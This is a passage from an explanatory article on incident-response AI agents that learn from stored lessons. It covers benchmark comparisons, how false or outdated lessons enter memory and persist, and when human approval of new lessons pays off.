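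The team's full paper corrects this. Li and colleagues had SDO learn from 50 incidents, then froze its memory and tested it on 30 incidents that repeated the earlier faults with different details and 30 incidents with new faults. *Exo* (2026) describes a similar test of another self-revising agent, which learned from 21 incidents and was then tested on 20 from the same fault families in different applications. The table compares each agent's results without and with what it had learned, except in the OpsHarness row, where the baseline is the plain agents.

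| Test | Relation to earlier incidents | Time | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDO, in SIGOPS | Same benchmark as before | 38% less | Not reported |
| SDO, in Li and colleagues | Known faults, different details | Median 584 seconds, then 282 | 63%, then 60% |
| SDO, in Li and colleagues | New faults | Similar | 57% in both cases |
| *Exo* | Known families of fault, new applications | Median 81 seconds, then 53 | Comparable |
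| OpsHarness, public benchmarks | Later incidents on the same systems | Mean 317 seconds, then 325 | 36%, then 59% |

(For SDO in the full paper, the time runs from the start of the fault until the agent declares it resolved. For Exo and OpsHarness, it covers only the diagnosis.)

Memory made SDO and Exo faster on familiar faults, but no more accurate. The drop in accuracy from 63 to 60 per cent is a single incident out of 30. OpsHarness became much more accurate, but no faster. This may be because OpsHarness gets the actual cause from an engineer, whereas SDO learns from repairs that its own detectors classified as successful. But Exo also received feedback while it learned, so this is at best part of the explanation.

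Huang and colleagues don't report separate results for repeated and new faults. Many of their test incidents must have repeated earlier ones, since one of the two benchmarks consists of a few kinds of fault that researchers injected into three small systems. Most of the incidents that OpsHarness still got wrong involved a kind of fault it hadn't encountered before. So there is fairly strong evidence that agents benefit from their own lessons when a fault is familiar, but almost no evidence that they benefit when it is new.

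That still leaves plenty of value, as Huang and colleagues cite a finding that 36.2 per cent of incidents with a written troubleshooting guide occur at least twice. There is also some reassurance in how the agent handled new faults. In 9 of those 30 incidents, SDO's detectors brought up playbooks that didn't apply, and the agent checked them and set them aside. It used about 18 per cent more tokens at the median than an agent with no memory, but was about as fast and accurate.

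### How false lessons get in

A false lesson that seems to apply is harder to discard than an irrelevant one. Amazon's Kiro team found that false lessons can accumulate easily. Its triage agent stores each correction once and loads it into every later session, and it had hundreds of corrections by the time of Somarouthu's article. At one stage, the software saved whatever text was pending when a session ended. If a session was interrupted, that text could be a raw ticket comment, which the agent then read as operating advice in later sessions.

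The team added a check on the format of each lesson before the software saves it, and a nightly job that prunes the store. Somarouthu doesn't report how long the fragments stayed in the store or how many investigations they affected. The format check should keep out most stray comments, but not a well-formed lesson such as "release 412 slowed checkout in the west". The team is stricter with new playbooks, and has engineers review the agent's drafts.

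Engineers also make mistakes. Huang and colleagues describe an incident at Company A in which the engineer on call saw database sessions fall from 391 to 52 and concluded that the database was closing connections. Half an hour later, another engineer reported that fixing the database hadn't helped. The cause was a container (an isolated program) whose processor use had jumped from 1.6 to 98 per cent. The engineer then wrote down that session counts fluctuate under load and are unreliable on their own, and six days later used this lesson to resolve a similar incident quickly.

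A system that had stored the first diagnosis would have learned the opposite. OpsHarness reduces this risk by asking for feedback only after the incident ends. But in the checkout incident, an operator at 14:40 could have believed it was over and confirmed release 412 as the cause. The first gate measures accuracy against the operator's answer, so it would then have favoured any lesson that led the agent to blame the release.

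The second gate might catch such a lesson if the other incidents have correct answers and some of them resemble this one. Suppose a lesson would cause a wrong diagnosis in 1 incident in 20, and the gate uses 20 past incidents chosen at random. The chance that none of them exposes the problem is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. A human owner could miss it too, because she would be reading the same incident record, but she may know something that isn't in the record, such as that the new code was switched off.

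It would help the person approving a lesson to see where it came from. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined 355 cases in which an agent failed a task with stored lessons after solving it three times out of three without them. A language model traced 52 per cent of the failures to a lesson the agent had followed. Most often the lesson was wrong, but sometimes it was sound but didn't fit the task, or the agent misused it.

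The researchers then linked each lesson to a record of the task that produced it, so the agent could look up the evidence. On tasks the agent could normally solve without memory, the failure rate fell from 6.5 per cent with the lessons alone to 4.5 per cent with the links. The tasks were things like household simulations and shopping requests, not infrastructure incidents, but an operator or owner could use the same links. Anyone who doubted the lesson about release 412 could open the incident record and see that checkout had slowed down again at 15:00.

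### Agents that read their own output

D'Antonio and Xie advise teams not to give an agent direct access to its own feedback. They warn that an agent that can write a wrong assessment and read it later will "convince itself to suggest bad solutions". They don't describe the incident behind this advice, but their agent had a store of its previous replies to tickets. An old guess in such a store can look like independent support for a new one. If the agent blames a release in March and finds that reply in April, the reply gives it no new evidence for blaming a release again.

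Deleting the false lesson may not undo the damage. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle called error reproduction. A false rule influences what the agent does, those actions go into the record, and the agent later derives the same rule from that record. The error then no longer depends on the original rule. In the checkout case, a team that deleted the lesson about releases might still have ten trajectories in which the agent rolled back a release and checkout recovered, and the agent could relearn the lesson from them.

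Wang and colleagues tested an agent that keeps the records but works out new advice for each task and discards it afterwards. Across three benchmarks and three models, this agent had the highest overall success rate of the designs they compared. They acknowledge that errors can still persist in the records.

Repeated rewriting can also make an agent's lessons worse, even when every lesson starts from a correct answer. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 19 puzzles that it could solve without memory. The model updated a set of written lessons after each puzzle, with the correct solutions available throughout. After ten rounds, it could solve only 10 of the 19. When it wrote its lessons from all the puzzles at once, it still solved every one. The rewriting had dropped useful details and turned narrow lessons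 into overly general rules. In another test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 had full control of their own memory, and their performance improved at first and then declined.

But keeping everything in its original form isn't a solution for incidents. Li and colleagues tested several versions of their agent on 200 incidents. Without memory, the agent fully resolved 62.7 per cent. When it could search and choose among the complete histories of its earlier incidents, it resolved only 31.8 per cent. It tended to settle on the first history that looked relevant, even when later evidence pointed elsewhere. With SDO's playbooks and detectors, it resolved 65.4 per cent.

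Diviner and OpsHarness both learn from their own work by adding causes that a responder has confirmed, so Amazon's advice can't mean that agents should never do this. *ActionNex* (2026) describes an outage manager that continually writes the outcomes of completed actions to its memory. An outcome is better than a guess, but one such as "we rolled back and checkout recovered" doesn't confirm the cause. A team could let the agent search its past queries and their results, but withhold its past conclusions until someone has confirmed them.

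### Lessons that go out of date

A lesson that is true when an engineer approves it can also become false a month later. SIGOPS gives the example of a service that crashes unless a certain setting is present. Once programmers remove that dependency, an agent that still follows the lesson will waste time on a cause that can no longer occur, or put the useless setting back. In response to its own outdated document, the Kiro team began asking after a bad session what had misled the agent, and correcting that document as well as the agent.

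SDO automatically checks for outdated lessons. When programmers remove or rename something in the code, the software marks any playbook or detector that refers to it, and the agent reviews the marked item after the next incident. The check would miss a change that doesn't remove or rename anything, such as switching on release 412 in the west. Some Amazon engineers in the runbook study wanted the agent to compare the runbooks with the live system at regular intervals, but D'Antonio and Xie hadn't built that.

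Li and colleagues reject the simplest approach, deleting lessons that nobody has used for a while, because a playbook that applies once a year may be the one the agent needs most. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) supports their caution. In its tests, which involved facts such as where a user lives, dropping a current fact that the agent needed did substantially more damage than keeping an outdated one. An expiry date on a correction should therefore prompt someone to recheck it rather than trigger automatic deletion.

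An agent may not act on a lesson even when it is correct and current. In 55 test episodes in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the software retrieved records that included the latest correct value, but the agent acted on that value in only 30. After approving a change, a team still has to check that the agent uses it.

### Which changes need a person's approval

Whether to wait for approval depends mainly on how long a false lesson would otherwise survive. Let *q* be the chance that a new lesson is false and *c* the chance that a reviewer catches it. Each time it applies, a false lesson adds *h* minutes to an incident and a sound one saves *s* minutes. Approval takes *w* days, and without it a false lesson stays in use for *T* days. If the lesson applies equally often throughout, approval saves time when

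*q* × *c* × *h* × *T* > (1 − *q*) × *s* × *w*.

Suppose one lesson in ten is false, reviewers catch half of the false ones, and approval takes two days. Each time a lesson is applied, a false one wastes an hour and a sound one saves 20 minutes. Approval is worthwhile if a false lesson would otherwise last more than 12 days. This threshold doesn't depend on how often the lesson applies, because the time approval saves and the time it loses grow in proportion. The calculation leaves out the reviewer's time, which matters more when a lesson rarely applies.

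None of these systems has a published figure for *T*. It is probably short when a lesson obviously fails at the next alarm, and very long when the lesson produces plausible diagnoses and temporary recoveries. The rollback of release 412 is an example of the second kind, which is also the hardest for automatic checks to detect.

A team could let a new lesson take effect immediately, but only on the affected service and labeled as unconfirmed, and have it expire after a day or two unless an engineer approves it. Under this rule, Vigil's second customer would still have received the workaround that afternoon. This suggestion is untested, and it works only if engineers review the lessons before they expire.

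The operator who made the correction is not always the right person to approve it. She knows the incident best, but she has just dealt with an outage and may be mistaken about the cause. Meta gives the decision to whoever owns the skill or workflow, which makes sense because that engineer will have to work with the change. In the checkout incident, the operator could record for herself, with an expiry date, that release 412 was switched off in the west that afternoon. The database's owner could confirm that the stock report shares its connections with checkout. The instruction to check the switches before blaming any release would affect every team's investigations, so one team's approval shouldn't be enough.
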